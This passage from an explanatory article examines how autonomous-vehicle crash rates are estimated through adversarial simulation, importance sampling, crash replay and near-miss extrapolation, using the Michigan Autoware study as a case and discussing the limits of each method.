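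They addressed this by changing the traffic only at critical moments. At every other step the true and sampling probabilities are equal, so the weight is 1. In 2023 they and their colleagues published a method called dense reinforcement learning, which trains the surrounding cars to challenge the tested one. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, the method removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments such as a driver running a red light. The team reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

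### A crash rate for Autoware

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Michigan researchers have since used this kind of test to estimate a crash rate for a complete driving system. For each nearby car, the program multiplies the probability of every possible manoeuvre by the chance that it would cause a crash, and adds up the results. It then makes the car with the highest total more likely to make a dangerous move, while all the others drive normally.

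*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, on about 3,500 laps of a simulated version of Mcity's roads. The estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles in Michigan's crash records.

The test also exposed faults that nobody had scripted. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck, but only when the two cars were in particular positions relative to each other. The developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also failed to slow for aggressive drivers when it had right of way. It once stopped in a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights.

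This estimate of crash risk has several limits. Autoware crashed so often that plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, whereas a car as safe as a human driver would take 33 million miles to crash that many times. The test therefore doesn't show how well the method would measure the risk of a car that crashes as rarely as Waymo's. The researchers also gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. And the estimate is older than its date suggests, since *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) already described a test of the same size.

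The simulator's validation is weaker than it looks because much of its agreement with real crash rates probably comes from tuning. Its simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the recorded 3.00. But Liu and colleagues create crashes by making simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, and they adjust how often this happens until the mix of crash types matches real records. A stronger test would be to tune the simulator in one city and predict the crash rate in another. Human crash rates differ so much between cities that a correct prediction would be unlikely to be luck.

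The researchers also tested Autoware on 14 separate driving skills, and it passed 6. They judged each skill from a limited number of tests by assuming that software that handles one situation will probably handle similar ones. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) found that most of the eight open-source systems they tested were less consistent than this, and could pass a difficult test but fail an easier one. Importance sampling doesn't depend on such consistency, because it counts crashes without inferring anything from passes in similar situations. Its estimate can still be less precise for inconsistent software, because the failures are harder to find.

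Li and colleagues also object that many tests put a car in situations where no car could avoid a crash, and then count the crash as a failure. Weighting removes most of this problem from an estimated crash rate, because it counts unavoidable crashes only as often as they would happen in real traffic.

### Replaying human crashes

Engineers can also take dangerous scenarios from real crashes. They use police reports, measurements and vehicle data to reconstruct each vehicle's path and speed, then replace one of the human drivers with the driving software and simulate the scene again. Ideally they test the software in both roles, as the driver who created the danger and as the one who had to respond. Responding is usually harder, since software that never speeds or runs red lights avoids creating many of these dangers. If the vehicles still collide, engineers can estimate the harm with an injury-risk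 curve.

Timing can make a replay misleading. If the software drives more slowly than the person did, it may reach the junction two seconds later and miss the other vehicle. This would look like an avoided crash, although on a real road the software might meet a different car at that moment. A fair replay must have both vehicles reach the point of conflict at the same time, with the software travelling at a speed it would plausibly have chosen.

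The share of crashes avoided is also only part of the machine's crash rate:

machine crash rate = human crash rate × share not avoided + rate of new crashes

Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles and the software avoids 80% of them in replay, leaving 0.8 per million miles. If the software also causes 1 new crash per million miles, its rate is 1.8, and the real reduction is 55% instead of 80%. Replay can't measure these new crashes, because crash records leave out situations that people handle easily but software may not, such as staying behind police cars during a traffic break.

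Researchers can check replay results against a fleet's crash record. For example, Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much larger in intersection crashes than in front-to-rear ones, so a replay of human crashes from the same cities should show a similar difference. If the replay predicted an equally large reduction for both types, it would probably be missing new crashes, such as those in which drivers rear-end a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly.

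### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are commonly measured by post-encroachment time, the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. A time of zero means a collision. In 150 simulated encounters between Autoware and a pedestrian at a crosswalk, Liu and colleagues found no collisions, but in six of them Autoware entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it.

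Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, and engineers also use it to estimate the height of rare floods. To apply it to traffic, researchers record the gap in every encounter and keep only those below a threshold, for instance one second. For each of these they calculate x, the amount by which the gap fell short of the threshold. They then fit a standard formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

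probability that the shortfall exceeds x = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of a shortfall, and ξ determines how quickly larger shortfalls become rare. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). If the threshold is one second, a crash is a shortfall of the full second, so the crash rate is the near-miss rate multiplied by the probability at x = 1.

Suppose a fleet has 500 near misses per million miles and σ is 0.2 seconds:

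| ξ | Share of near misses that become crashes | Crashes per million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 8.7 |

Near misses accumulate much faster than crashes. This fleet would have 100 near misses in 200,000 miles, and probably no more than one crash. But 100 near misses typically leave a standard error of about 0.1 in ξ, which is too large to distinguish neighbouring rows of the table. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 10,000 near misses, or 20 million miles.

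Simple extrapolation can greatly overestimate how often rarer near misses occur. In O'Kelly and colleagues' 1.3 million plain runs, the time to collision fell below 0.20 seconds in 1,860 of every million runs and below 0.19 seconds in 1,330, a drop of 28%. If the frequency had kept falling by 28% for each further hundredth of a second, about 250 runs per million would have fallen below 0.14 seconds. The measured figure was 12.4, so the extrapolation is 20 times too high.

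Part of the explanation is that the study measured danger by the time to collision from the tested car's centre but stopped each run when the car's body made contact, so very small values were almost impossible. A formula with a negative ξ could have fitted that bend, but the events at 0.19 and 0.20 seconds gave little indication of it.

Checking the method on real roads would mean forecasting one year's crashes from the previous year's near misses. Waymo has probably had enough injury crashes to do this with its own logs.

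The method also assumes that a crash is a near miss that went slightly further. This is reasonable for a driver who brakes a little late, but less so for software that does not react at all, as with the Waymo that entered a flooded road in Atlanta at normal speed. A car with such a fault might have very few near misses until it first met the hazard. Near misses are therefore a better guide to ordinary errors of timing and distance than to failures on out-of-distribution scenes.

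### What the traffic model leaves out

Any crash rate estimated from simulation depends on the traffic model, P(x). Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are correct on average for the simulated traffic. If that traffic is unrealistic, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct the resulting error. Norden and colleagues concede that no search method can correct for a poor simulator, and Sinha and colleagues note that all failures in their work are, by definition, within the modelled domain.

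Incorrect probabilities are the easier problem because the tester can correct the estimate without running the simulations again. In the braking example, if the car ahead actually braked hard in 3 of every 10,000 scenarios, the weights would triple and the estimate would rise to three in a million. Researchers can therefore report the range of crash rates across plausible traffic models, or the worst rate in that range, which is one of the remedies Sinha and colleagues point to.

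Reweighting can't help with an event that the model never produces. In Koopman's example, a car faces 100,000 rare kinds of surprise. If a simulator included 90% of them, the car would still meet one of the missing kinds every 10 million miles, however long the simulation had run.

Defenders of simulation can reply that the range of simulated scenes keeps growing. Fleet operators can load each strange encounter into a simulator and create thousands of variations. New scenario generators also learn from crash records. CrashSim, described in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), retrieves real crashes similar to the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users, from their first intention to the collision. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) presents a method for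 generating varied collisions at urban intersections, including some with cyclists.

This reply works well when the danger comes from new combinations of familiar things. Nobody had to imagine Autoware's roundabout fault, because ordinary simulated traffic eventually produced the positions that triggered it. Such cases may be common. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. But the remaining crashes could include some of the worst, and a generator that has learned only from crashes between road users won't produce hazards such as floods.

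Generating more scenes also doesn't establish how likely each one is. Engineers can use a generated crash to find a fault, but they can't include it in a crash rate without knowing how often it would happen. Many models of human drivers also learn by imitation, like the software under test, so they are likely to be least realistic in rare situations, which influence the estimate most. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simulating realistic human behaviour over long periods and producing realistic sensor data both remain unsolved problems.

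Simulated comparisons between two versions of the same software are more dependable than simulated estimates of absolute crash rates. Both versions drive in the same simulated traffic, so many of the simulator's errors affect them equally, and a version that crashes twice as often in simulation is probably worse on the road too. A developer could use such comparisons to stop a bad update before release, but only if the simulator includes the scenes that the update affects. For example, a simulator without stopped school buses would not have revealed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release.
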